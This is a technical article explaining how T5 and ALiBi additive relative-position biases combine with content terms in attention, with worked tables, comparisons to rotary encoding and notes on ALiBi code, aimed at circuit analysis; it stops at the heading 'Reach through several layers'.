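# Additive relative-position biases in attention and what they do for circuit analysis

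## How attention scores work and why they need position

An additive relative-position bias is a number that some transformers add to their attention scores to account for word order. The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, and attention is the part of it that moves information from one word to another. The bias depends on how far apart two words are, not on which words they are. The two best-known versions are the bias in T5, a Google language model from 2019, and ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases), from 2021. Because both keep position separate from everything the model computes about the words themselves, they can make it easier to work out from a model's weights what its attention will do.

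### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This embedding is the starting value of a vector that the model keeps for each position in the text, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model has a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

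A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately, so information passes between positions only through attention. Attention consists of several heads, which run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the stream. A head's vectors often have 64 or 128 numbers, while the stream's vectors have hundreds or even tens of thousands.

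Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the residual stream x_i at position i into three short vectors: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. How much position i takes from position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j. The measure is a dot product, scaled by the square root of the vectors' length d:

content term(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

The attention logit, the score of one query-key pair, is this content term plus a positional bias if the model has one. The softmax turns all the logits of one query into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The head takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

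In a model that predicts the next token, a query may only use keys at its own position or earlier. Training makes predictions at every position of a text at once, so without this restriction the model could use the very token it is supposed to predict. A causal mask enforces the restriction. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) describes it as a matrix added to the query-key scores before the softmax. The matrix holds 0 for each permitted key and minus infinity (in practice a very large negative number) for each later one. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later keys get no weight.

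### A four-token example

In this example, a first-layer head processes the text "the cat the dog", with one token per word, in a model that has no positional signal. The query is the fourth token, "dog". A key's distance is the number of tokens it lies before the query, so "dog" is at distance 0. The head's matrices give a content term of 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". These numbers are invented, but a real head does the same arithmetic.

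| Key | Distance | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| cat | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The two copies of "the" get the same weight, although one is right next to "dog" and the other is three tokens back. In the first layer, the residual stream holds only the token's embedding, so both copies start from the same vector. W_K maps them to the same key, which gives the same dot product with any query. This is true for every choice of W_Q and W_K, so training cannot make a head of this kind give more weight to the article that belongs to "dog" than to the one that belongs to "cat".

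Without position information, a head's output at a given token doesn't depend on distance or word order. If the text were "cat the the dog", the query "dog" would be compared with the same keys and values, and the head would add the same vector to the stream. Likewise, the output at the full stop is identical for "the dog bit the man." and "the man bit the dog." *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) states the general result for attention without a mask. For an input X and any reordering P of its rows, Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), so shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way and changes nothing else.

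The causal mask weakens this result a little. In the example, the first "the" can attend only to itself, while the second can also attend to "cat", so the two copies leave the first layer with different residual streams. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes this as an implicit dependence on position, and deeper layers can make some use of it. But the mask only separates earlier tokens from later ones, which, as Li also points out, gives a direction but no fine measure of distance. It doesn't break the tie in the table, because both copies of "the" come before "dog" and the mask adds 0 to each score.

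### Reading a head from its weights

Circuit analysis is the attempt to work out, from the weights of a trained network, what procedure the network carries out. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. It is easier to run an attention head on some text and look at where the attention goes, but that only covers the text someone tried. The appeal of working from the weights is that the resulting description covers every text.

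For attention, the route from weights to behaviour starts with one line of algebra. Write out the dot product in full:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_Qᵀ W_K. This product is called the QK circuit, and it determines which tokens attend to which. The OV circuit, the product of W_O and W_V, determines what the head writes once the attention weights are set. An analyst can study the two circuits separately. Recording the attention weights from one run of an attention-only model and holding them fixed in a second run makes the model's output a linear function of the tokens, apart from some rescaling described below.

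In the first layer there is a further step. There, x_i is just a column of the embedding matrix W_E, so the analyst can multiply everything out:

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

The result is a square table with a row for every possible query token and a column for every possible key token. The logits in the four-token example come from the "dog" row. After division by √d, they are 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and we can find them without running the model.

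Elhage and colleagues did this for small models that have attention layers and no MLPs. They found a kind of error that follows from the split into two circuits. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV circuit makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever a query attends to "keep". The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Errors of this sort were very common in the expanded weights. Reading the weights can explain such a mistake, which looks inexplicable from the outside.

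The table has limits even in the first layer. With 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries. Its rows are also hard to compare, because adding the same constant to every logit of one query leaves the softmax unchanged. An entry of 2 may indicate strong attention in the row for "dog" but none in the row for "cat", and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put the rows on one scale. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, is another complication, though in the first layer one can apply it to the embeddings in advance. The problem is more serious in later layers, where the stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so a table of token pairs no longer accounts for everything in it.

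Two kinds of head are important in this work, and both involve position. One is the previous-token head, which attends mostly to the token just before the query, whatever that token is. This gives each position information about the token before it.

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. At the second "the" in "the cat the", it attends to "cat" and raises the probability of "cat" as the next token.

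The tie between the two copies of "the" shows that a first-layer head cannot be a previous-token head on content alone. It would have to favour distance 1 for any token, and the table has no entry for distance. Elhage and colleagues left position out of their equations, largely because there were several competing methods of encoding it, which would have made the algebra messier. But the heads they studied did use position, and their one-layer models tended to have a few that were mainly positional, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before. These models add a vector of sine and cosine values for each position just before the multiplication by W_Q and W_K. The same two matrices therefore act on position as well as content, and the table of token pairs gives only part of the logit.

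### How models supply position

The original 2017 transformer adds a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so their dot product depends on their content and on the distance between the two tokens. A relative-position bias adds a number that depends on this distance to the attention logit, leaving the embeddings, queries and keys unchanged.

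T5 learns its biases during training, with one value for each range of distances, while ALiBi uses a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance, faster in some heads than in others. Press and colleagues implement ALiBi by adding the penalties to the mask matrix. This is a natural place for them because the causal mask also adds a number to each logit based only on position, though it can only allow or block attention.

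For circuit analysis it matters a good deal where position enters. With q and k standing for a query at position i and a key at position j before any rotation, and R for the rotations, the two relative schemes give these logits, in the notation of Li slightly simplified:

bias: q · k / √d + b(i − j)

rotary: (R_i q) · (R_j k) / √d

An additive bias adds position to the attention score as a separate term, so the QK circuit stays a single matrix. In the first layer, the table of token pairs still gives the whole content term. Rotary encoding puts a rotation between the query and key matrices, which in effect gives a different QK matrix for each distance. An analyst studying how "dog" attends to "the" therefore has to specify the distance between them.

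Unfortunately for circuit analysis, large language models now usually use rotary encoding. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) call it the default in *When Attention Goes Blind*, and suggest that one reason is that it did better than ALiBi in later comparisons. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) lists the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families as using it. Some newer models use it differently or not at all. Li's survey, which goes up to August 2026, includes Kimi K3, which has no explicit position encoding in its attention. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), a comparison of 22 open-weight models, includes designs that vary the scheme from layer to layer. For instance, SmolLM3 has no position encoding in some layers, and Gemma 4 uses different rotary settings in different layers. None of these designs goes back to an additive bias.

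The T5 family still uses additive biases, as do a fair number of models built with ALiBi. Schröder and colleagues list 29 ALiBi models, aiming to cover every one with a publication. The largest is BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters and several smaller versions. The list also includes MPT, Baichuan-13B, the Arabic-English Jais models and a few text encoders such as MosaicBERT. Li puts the whole Falcon series under ALiBi, but Schröder and colleagues include only the two Falcon-RW models. The narrower entry is probably safer to rely on because it names the specific models. An analysis that depends on position being a separate term applies to T5 and ALiBi models, but it does not carry over to Llama or DeepSeek without changes.

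## How a bias and content combine in the softmax

T5 and ALiBi models add position to the attention logit as a separate term. But a head mixes value vectors according to its attention weights, and the softmax that computes those weights turns the sum in the logit into a product. This step preserves part of the separation between content and position exactly and loses the rest.

### From a sum to a product

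Write c_ij for the content term of query i and key j, and b(d) for the positional bias at distance d. (From here on, d is a distance and no longer the length of the vectors.) The logit is c_ij + b(i − j). The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the attention weight is

a_ij = exp(c_ij) × K(i − j) / Z_i

Here K(d) = exp(b(d)) is the positional kernel, and Z_i is the row sum of exp(c_ik) × K(i − k) over all the keys k that query i may attend to. The kernel multiplies a key's unnormalised weight by a factor that depends only on the head and the distance. In ALiBi, a key at distance d loses m × d from its logit, where m is the head's slope, so K(d) = exp(−m d). With a slope of 0.5, each extra token of distance multiplies the unnormalised weight by 0.61.

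Now compare two keys, j and k, in the same row. Both weights have Z_i in the denominator, so it cancels from their ratio:

log(a_ij / a_ik) = (c_ij − c_ik) + (b(i − j) − b(i − k))

The left side is the log-odds between the two keys, measured in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The right side is exactly the sum of a content difference and a position difference. An analyst can compute the position difference from the biases without knowing the tokens. No other key appears in the formula, so a longer context changes the weights in the row but not the log-odds between these two keys, as long as their content terms stay the same.

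Only differences between a head's biases affect its attention weights, so a learned T5 bias of 2 at some distance can be interpreted only by comparing it with the same head's biases at other distances.

The attention weights don't split into a content term plus a position term, because the normalizer Z_i depends on the content and distance of every key in the row.

### A worked example

Suppose a head has a slope of 0.5 and a query has three relevant keys, at distances 0, 1 and 5. The keys in between have content terms low enough to ignore.

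| Distance | Content term | Bias | Logit | Weight from content alone | Weight from kernel alone | Weight from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.592 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.359 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.936 | 0.049 | 0.629 |

Content alone puts nearly all the attention on the far key, and the kernel alone puts nearly all of it on the two close ones. When the two are added, the far key still gets most of the attention. Its log-odds against the query's own token are 4 from content and −2.5 from position, for a total of 1.5. That gives odds of about 4.5 to 1, which matches the ratio of their attention weights, 0.629 to 0.140.

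The last column is not the average of the two before it. To get it, multiply them row by row and rescale the products so that they add up to one. A second way of writing this is more informative. With p_ij for the weight from content alone,

a_ij = p_ij × K(i − j) / K̄_i

where K̄_i is the average of the kernel over the row, with each key counted in proportion to its p. In the example K̄_i is 0.122. The kernel at distance 5 is 0.082, which is below this average, so the far key loses weight. At distance 1 the kernel is 0.607, about five times the average. The weight of that key rises from 0.047 to 0.231, even though ALiBi has lowered its logit.

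One way to test the bias is to set it to zero, but how the attention then changes depends on the content. The next table keeps the two close keys as they were and varies only the content term of the far key.

| Content term of far key | Far key, with bias | Far key, no bias | Key at distance 1, with bias | Key at distance 1, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.620 | 0.705 |
| 4 | 0.629 | 0.936 | 0.231 | 0.047 |
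| 10 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Removing the bias multiplies the odds of the far key against the query's own token by e^2.5, or 12.2, in every row. But the far key's weight rises by 0.03 in the first row, 0.31 in the second and about 0.001 in the third. The weight of the key at distance 1 rises in the first row and falls in the second, although nothing about that key differs between the two rows.

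A small change ε in the logit of a key with weight a changes that weight by about a(1 − a)ε, which is largest at a = 0.5 and close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. A drop of 0.31 in a key's attention weight due to the bias therefore applies only to one query in one text, whereas a head whose bias lowers the logit of a key at distance 5 by 2.5 nats, relative to the query's own token, does so on every text.

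### The row sum and the length of the context

The row sum also determines how attention changes as a text gets longer. In the simplest case, every content term is zero and Z_i is the kernel summed over the distances from 0 to i. For ALiBi this is a geometric series that stays below 1/(1 − e^−m) for any text length. With a slope of m = 0.5, the limit is 2.54. With no bias, every key adds 1, so the sum grows without limit. The following table gives the weight on the query's own token.

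| Keys in the row | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.01 | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.396 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.393 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.393 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The steep head levels off by the tenth token. The gentle head behaves almost like a head without a bias for the first ten tokens, then levels off between 100 and 1,000 tokens. Without a bias, each new token dilutes the attention on all the others. T5 has the same dilution at long range, because all distances beyond a certain point share one bias value.

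The conclusion also holds for real, nonzero content terms, as long as they stay within some range. If they all lie between −C and C, the keys at distance D or more together add at most e^C × e^(−mD) / (1 − e^−m) to the row sum. With a slope of m = 0.5 and C = 5, all keys at distance 40 or more together get less than 0.02% of the attention, however long the text is.

This changes how large a content advantage a distant key needs to stand out. Suppose one key has a higher content score than all the others, whose scores are equal. Without a bias, it needs an advantage of about log n nats to get half of the attention among n keys, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 keys and 9.2 for 10,000. With a slope of 0.5, the required advantage hardly depends on the length of the text, but it grows with the key's distance. At distance 20 it is about 10.9 nats, of which 10 only cancel the bias.

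A bias depends only on distance, but the attention weights also depend on the query's position in the text, because the softmax sums over fewer keys when the query is near the start. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) derives this for rotary models, and the algebra is the same for an additive bias. If every logit is a function f of distance, the softmax denominator for a query at position i is the sum of exp(f(d)) from d = 0 to d = i, which depends on i even though no logit does. If the infinite sum converges, this dependence fades as i grows.

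They also looked for such a dependence in three rotary models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each head, they first fitted one free value per distance, then added the absolute positions of query and key as predictors and measured the increase in the fraction of variance explained. Averaged over heads, the increase was only 0.014 to 0.018. For queries among the first five tokens, it was 0.25 to 0.31. It fell about fourfold over the next seven positions and was minor after the first 25. A row sum that changes fastest at the start of the text would produce this pattern.

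To separate the causes, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask, so that every query had the same number of keys. The gain for the first five positions dropped by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. They attribute the lost gain to the row sum and the remaining gain to position information inside the content term.

These percentages are less reliable than the algebra. The paper defines the fit on logits, and a row sum cannot change a logit in its own layer, so some of the drop may come from how the activations change when the mask is removed from a network trained with it. The figures are also inconsistent. For Llama-3.2-3B, 35% of the gain remains without the mask when averaged over the whole model, but between 50% and 70% remains in every layer, and an overall share cannot be lower than the share in every part.

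### How the terms differ between schemes

Other schemes put more than one position term in the logit, or none that is independent of content. With absolute embeddings, each vector is the sum of a token part e and a position part p, so expanding the score with the QK circuit M gives four terms. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani, 2018) instead adds to each key a learned vector r for the offset, which gives a term that multiplies the query by r.

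| Scheme | Attention logit, leaving out the scaling | What the position part depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute embeddings | e_iᵀMe_j + e_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMe_j + p_iᵀMp_j | both positions and both tokens |
| Shaw and colleagues | q_i · k_j + q_i · r(i − j) | distance and the query's content |
| T5 and ALiBi | q_i · k_j + b(i − j) | distance |
| Rotary | q_iᵀ R(j − i) k_j | distance and the content of both |

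The simplicity of the T5 and ALiBi row has a price. Take one query token in the first layer, and two possible keys, "the" and "cat", at distances 1 and 2. With an additive bias, the logits must satisfy

ℓ(the, 1) + ℓ(cat, 2) = ℓ(the, 2) + ℓ(cat, 1)

because both sides add up the same two content terms and the same two biases. The head can favour "cat", and it can favour distance 2. It can even favour "cat" at distance 2 over everything else, by giving a bonus to each. But it cannot favour "the" at distance 1 together with "cat" at distance 2 over the opposite pairing. A rotary head can.

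### Does it matter that the bias is additive?

In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) test how this difference affects training. They class absolute embeddings, T5 and ALiBi as additive and rotary encoding as multiplicative. Their general formula for the additive class has the four terms from the table plus a bias. They keep all four terms even for T5 and ALiBi, since deeper layers can pick up position in the residual stream.

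The models were small six-layer transformers with 16 heads, trained on random sequences of up to 128 tokens. In the first task, each sequence contains two trigger words, and the model has to say which range the distance between them falls in. This requires both recognizing the trigger words and knowing where they are. In the second task, the model counts how often any of 20 trigger words occurs, so position is irrelevant.

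On the distance task, the rotary model reached 92.64% accuracy and a model without position encoding reached 3.51%. Absolute embeddings came second, ALiBi did poorly, and a learned T5-style bias failed completely. On the counting task, the model without position encoding reached 77.69%, ahead of the rotary model at 69.43%. The learned bias also did well, which Gu and colleagues attribute to training shrinking it towards zero. ALiBi did worst, since its slopes are fixed and training cannot shrink them.

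When one trigger word attends to the other in an ALiBi head, the weight falls as the distance grows, so the size of the head's output carries information about the distance, and a later MLP could in principle recover it. The paper therefore goes too far when it explains the first result by saying that additive biases have no way to tie content to position. The experiment shows what six-layer models learned in 100 epochs, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a bias can express. The theoretical argument has a similar gap. It proves that the gradient signal for the distance task can cancel to zero under ALiBi by constructing a batch of inputs in opposed pairs, and ordinary training batches need not have that structure.

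In the rotary model, setting the output of a single first-layer head to zero cut accuracy on the distance task by about 60%, while removing any other head made almost no difference. One or two rotary heads were enough for near-best accuracy when the remaining heads had no position encoding. No single head stood out in the ALiBi and learned-bias models, but this doesn't show that additive biases spread positional work over many heads. The learned-bias model failed the task and ALiBi did poorly on it, so there was little accuracy to lose by removing a head.

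Gu and colleagues also tried multi-head latent attention, a design from DeepSeek's models in which each head's score is the sum of an unrotated part and a rotated part. It scored 88.34% on the distance task and 97.41% on counting, and no single head was indispensable. The counting score is almost 20 points above that of the model with no position encoding. Better handling of position probably can't explain the whole gap, and latent attention differs from ordinary attention in other ways, such as compressing the keys.

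### Rotary scores in two parts

In several kinds of rotary model, the score has an unrotated and a rotated part, which looks a lot like a content term plus a positional bias. The Pythia models, for example, rotate only a quarter of the coordinates of each query and key, whereas Llama rotates all of them. When only some coordinates are rotated, *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the dot product as a sum over rotated pairs of coordinates plus a sum over unrotated coordinates. The unrotated sum is an ordinary content term, with the same QK matrix at every distance.

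The rotated sum, however, is not a bias. Rotary encoding treats the coordinates in pairs and turns each pair by a fixed angle θ per token of distance. One pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(θd + φ)

to the score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and key within that pair, and φ is the angle between them before any rotation. All three come from the content. Suppose θ is 1 radian and |q| and |k| are both 2. If query and key point the same way, the pair contributes 4 at distance 0 and −3.96 at distance 3. If a different token makes the key point the opposite way, it contributes −4 at distance 0 and 3.96 at distance 3. The preferred distance has flipped because the token changed, which an additive bias does not allow. The rotated part would be a true positional bias only if every token had the same query and the same key in these coordinates.

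A trained model may still use some coordinates mostly for position and others mostly for content. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds that Gemma 7B, a rotary model from Google, uses the fastest-rotating coordinate pairs to build attention patterns based on position. Overall, Gemma relies much more on the slowest pairs, which the paper suggests may carry meaning. A slow pair hardly rotates over a short distance, so at that range it behaves almost like an unrotated pair.

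In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied a head in layer 14 of Pythia-1B. When the model completes strings of nested brackets, this head helps to find the opening bracket that the next closing bracket has to match. They split the head's score into two parts, one from the 64 query and key coordinates that are rotated and one from the 192 that are not. They then recomputed the attention from each part alone and counted how often the matching bracket got the highest weight.

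| Part of the score | Highest weight on the matching bracket |
|---|---|
| Full score | 17.57% |
| Unrotated coordinates only | 15.27% |
| Rotated coordinates only | 0.041% |

Most of the head's success at finding the bracket therefore comes from the unrotated coordinates. The figures for the two parts don't add up to the full figure, which is expected given the three-key example. The rotated part almost never finds the bracket alone, but adding it to the unrotated part gains 2.3 percentage points, presumably in cases where the unrotated scores are close. The 0.041% therefore doesn't measure position's contribution to the head's success.

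In a second test, Ji and colleagues replaced the matching bracket's key with a key from the same position in another string, where the opening bracket was of a different type. Over 6,212 swaps, the average attention on that position fell from 0.1833 to 0.0632. The rotation stayed the same, so the drop must come from content. But the swap replaced all 256 coordinates, including the rotated ones, so it doesn't show which coordinates account for the lost attention. "Content" in layer 14 also includes information from earlier layers about which brackets are still open.

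Multi-head latent attention builds the division into the architecture. The model first compresses the residual stream at each position into a short vector, from which it computes the values and the unrotated part of the keys. The rotated part of the key bypasses this vector. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained such a model with 114 million parameters, 48 unrotated and 16 rotated dimensions per head, and a compressed vector of 128 numbers. They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict various properties from that vector.

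In layer 12, a probe on the vector detected whether a token referred to a character in the story with 95.5% accuracy, the same as a probe on the full residual stream. A probe for which of 16 sections of the text the token was in reached 21.7%, compared with 37.2% from the residual stream and 6.25% by chance. Since 21.7% is more than three times the chance rate, the vector still carries a fair amount of position information, which the unrotated part of the score can use, though S and colleagues call the result near chance and describe the vector as a pure representation of content. They are cautious about generalizing because the result comes from one small model fine-tuned on simple children's stories.

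The other part of the score depends on content as well as position. The model computes the rotated part of each key by multiplying the residual stream by a learned matrix and then rotating the result, so two different tokens at the same distance from the query will generally get different rotated scores.

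## ALiBi's slopes and how far each head can see

A head's slope determines its bias at every distance, so an analyst knows the positional term of every head in an ALiBi model such as BLOOM before looking at the weights. How much this reveals about where a head attends depends on the slope's size.

### The formula and the schedule

With c_ij for the content term, the attention logit in head h is

c_ij − m_h × (i − j)

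and a layer with n heads has the slopes

m_h = 2^(−8h/n), for h = 1, 2, …, n

In a layer with n heads, the first slope is 2^(−8/n) and each later slope is the previous one multiplied by that same factor, so the last is always 1/256. With 8 heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With 16 heads, they start at about 0.707, and every second slope is also in the 8-head set. All layers use the same slopes, and training doesn't change them. BLOOM-560M has 24 layers of 16 heads, so 24 heads share each slope, one per layer.

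Press and colleagues divide the dot product, but not the bias, by the square root of the vectors' dimension, so the slopes are already in nats. Dividing the slopes too would make them eight times too small in a head with 64-dimensional vectors.

Press and colleagues found the schedule by trial and error. They first made the slopes trainable, but those models didn't extrapolate well and trained 3% more slowly. They then tried about ten sets of fixed slopes. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0. Even random slopes drawn from an exponential distribution sometimes worked, though the results varied a lot. They chose the schedule on one dataset, WikiText-103, and kept it for a collection of books and for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Most later ALiBi models also use it.

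ALiBi was designed for extrapolation, which means training a model on short texts, which takes less compute, and then using it on longer ones. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next tokens more probability. The 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model, trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, reached a perplexity of 8.92 on texts of 2,048 tokens. A model with sinusoidal position embeddings reached 9.01 after training on 2,048 tokens at a time for the same number of GPU hours. The ALiBi models did best at about twice their training length and still did well at 10,000 tokens.

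An appendix to the same paper suggests that the models' lower perplexity on longer inputs didn't come from using the distant text. Press and colleagues had cut the test data into separate chunks, and the first few tokens of a chunk are hard to predict because they have little context. Longer chunks mean fewer such tokens, which lowers the perplexity even if the model ignores everything far away. When they repeated the test on WikiText-103 with full context for every prediction, a model trained on 512-token inputs had a perplexity of 17.98 with 512 tokens of context and 18.30 with 3,072, so the extra context didn't help.

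### The same bias in code

Much of the code for ALiBi models doesn't compute distances. It adds m × j, the slope times the position of the key, which gives the same attention because

−m(i − j) = −mi + mj

and −mi, which is the same for every key in the row, cancels in the softmax. *Attention with Linear Biases (ALiBi)*, an annotated implementation, gives this reason, and so does a comment in a copy of the BLOOM code on Hugging Face.

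Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the query is the fourth token of a text, at position 3.

| Key position | Distance | Bias from distance | Bias in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The two columns of biases differ by 1.5 in every row. In the code's version, the first token has a bias of 0 even though it has the largest penalty. This is easy to misread in the *alibi_utils* module of TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research. The module builds one row of biases per head and shares it among all queries. To get the penalty, an analyst has to subtract the bias at the query's own position from the bias at the key's position.

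The two versions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. The Hugging Face copy stores the biases by default in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 4 between 512 and 1,024. With a slope of 0.707, the keys at positions 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 should have biases of 707.1, 707.8 and 708.5. All three round to 708, so the difference in penalty between these neighbouring tokens disappears. Computing the bias from distance avoids this near the query, where the biases are small.

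Code also departs from the formula when the number of heads isn't a power of two. It takes the schedule for the next lower power of two, then gives the remaining heads every other slope from the schedule for twice that many heads, starting with the steepest. A layer with 12 heads gets the eight slopes from 1/2 to 1/256, followed by 0.707, 0.354, 0.177 and 0.088. Four of its heads have slopes below 1/16, compared with six under the formula. The slopes are also out of order, since the ninth head has the steepest. For such a model it is safer to take the slopes from the code.

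### What a slope guarantees

The table below covers the steepest, a middle and the gentlest slope of a 16-head model. The second and third columns assume a long text in which all content terms are equal. The last column shows by how much the content term for a key at distance 100 must exceed the one for the query's own token for both to get the same attention.

| Slope | Attention on the query's own token | Number of nearest tokens with half the attention | Content advantage needed at distance 100 |
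|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0.51 | about 1 | 71 nats |
| 0.031 | 0.031 | about 22 | 3.1 nats |
| 0.0039 | 0.0039 | about 177 | 0.39 nats |

The second column is 1 − e^(−m), which comes from summing the row as a geometric series. The third is log 2 / m, and the last is 100m.

An advantage of 71 nats means that content alone would have to favour the distant token by about 10^31 to 1. An analyst can therefore conclude from the slope that the steepest head attends only to nearby tokens, unless its content terms are enormous. For the gentlest head, the same distance lowers the score by 0.39 nats, which multiplies the weight by 0.68. A modest preference for certain tokens outweighs that, so an analyst can tell very little from the slope about where the head attends. The head may be local because its content terms favour close tokens, or it may attend to one particular word anywhere in the text.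 It may instead put most of its attention on the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern that researchers have also looked for in BLOOM.

Most heads fall between these extremes, and the effect of the bias on them depends on distance. At distance 100, the bias lowers the attention score by more than 10 nats in six of the 16 heads. At distance 2,000, it does so in 15 of them, and it lowers the score by 7.8 nats in the head with the smallest slope.

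Training can extend a head's reach even though its slope is fixed, because it can make the content terms larger. At a slope of 0.031, a key with a content advantage of 2 nats over the query's own token can be up to 64 tokens away before the bias cancels that advantage. If training makes W_Q five times as large, the advantage becomes 10 nats and the limit moves to 320 tokens. In the steepest head, the same change moves the limit from 3 tokens to 14. Training can thus extend a steep head's reach only a little in absolute terms, and only for keys that the content favours.

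No slope lets the bias pick out one exact distance, such as 1, because it is always highest at distance 0.

### ALiBi as a soft window

A head with windowed attention can use only the w most recent tokens. Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, argue that ALiBi is close to windowed attention, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. *Positional LSH*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the link exact by showing that ALiBi's bias matrix is an average of hard masks, each of which divides the text into blocks.

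An average of this kind can produce ALiBi's kernel if the text is cut at random, with a probability of 1 − e^(−m) between any two neighbouring tokens, and each query uses only the keys in its own block. The chance that no cut falls between a query and a key at distance d is then e^(−md), which is the kernel. Counting the query's own token, the average block reaches back about 2 tokens from the query at a slope of 0.707, 33 at 0.031 and 257 at 0.0039.

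Chi and colleagues tested the comparison on models with 12 layers of 12 heads and about 160 million parameters, trained on sequences of 512 tokens. In some models every head had the same slope, and in others a hard window replaced ALiBi. They measured perplexity on the same tokens and varied only how much text came before them, which avoids the problem with chunks. These are some of the results on scientific papers.

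| Attention | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, usual slopes | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |
| Slope 1 in all heads | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| Slope 0.0625 in all heads | 5.85 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| Slope 0.0156 in all heads | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| Window of 40 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Window of 100 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Window of 320 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

A model with the same steep slope in every head behaves like one with a short attention window. It predicts poorly, but its performance hardly changes with the length of the text. Models with gentle slopes or wide windows predict well at the training length and fail beyond it. A model with the usual mixture of slopes predicts about as well as one with the best single slope and gets only slightly worse on long texts.

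The paper also reports a model with a slope of 0.0039 in all heads, but its perplexities match those of two models with other slopes to the last digit, on two datasets. Three separately trained models are unlikely to produce identical results, so these figures may be a mistake. The printed formulas, taken literally, also divide the bias by the square root of the vectors' dimension. If the code did that too, the real slopes were one eighth of those in the table.

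Chi and colleagues conclude that ALiBi "does not in fact extrapolate", since its perplexity rises beyond the training length. This is true of the usual slopes, but in one variant with slopes four times gentler, perplexity fell from 5.50 to 5.31 at 1,024 tokens before rising. Press and colleagues got a similar result in their test with full context, where perplexity stayed nearly flat.

*Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (2023) proposes that a model is certain to be able to extrapolate if its kernel, summed over all distances, has a finite total. Every ALiBi slope meets this condition, because the kernel is a convergent geometric series. But the perplexity of the model with a slope of 0.0156 in all heads still went from 5.60 to 31.8. Over 512 tokens, the sum is already within 0.04% of its limit, so the training length wasn't too short for it to settle. With equal content terms, a head in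 that model puts almost no attention on anything more than 512 tokens away, so one layer's kernel can't explain the failure.

### Reach through several layers

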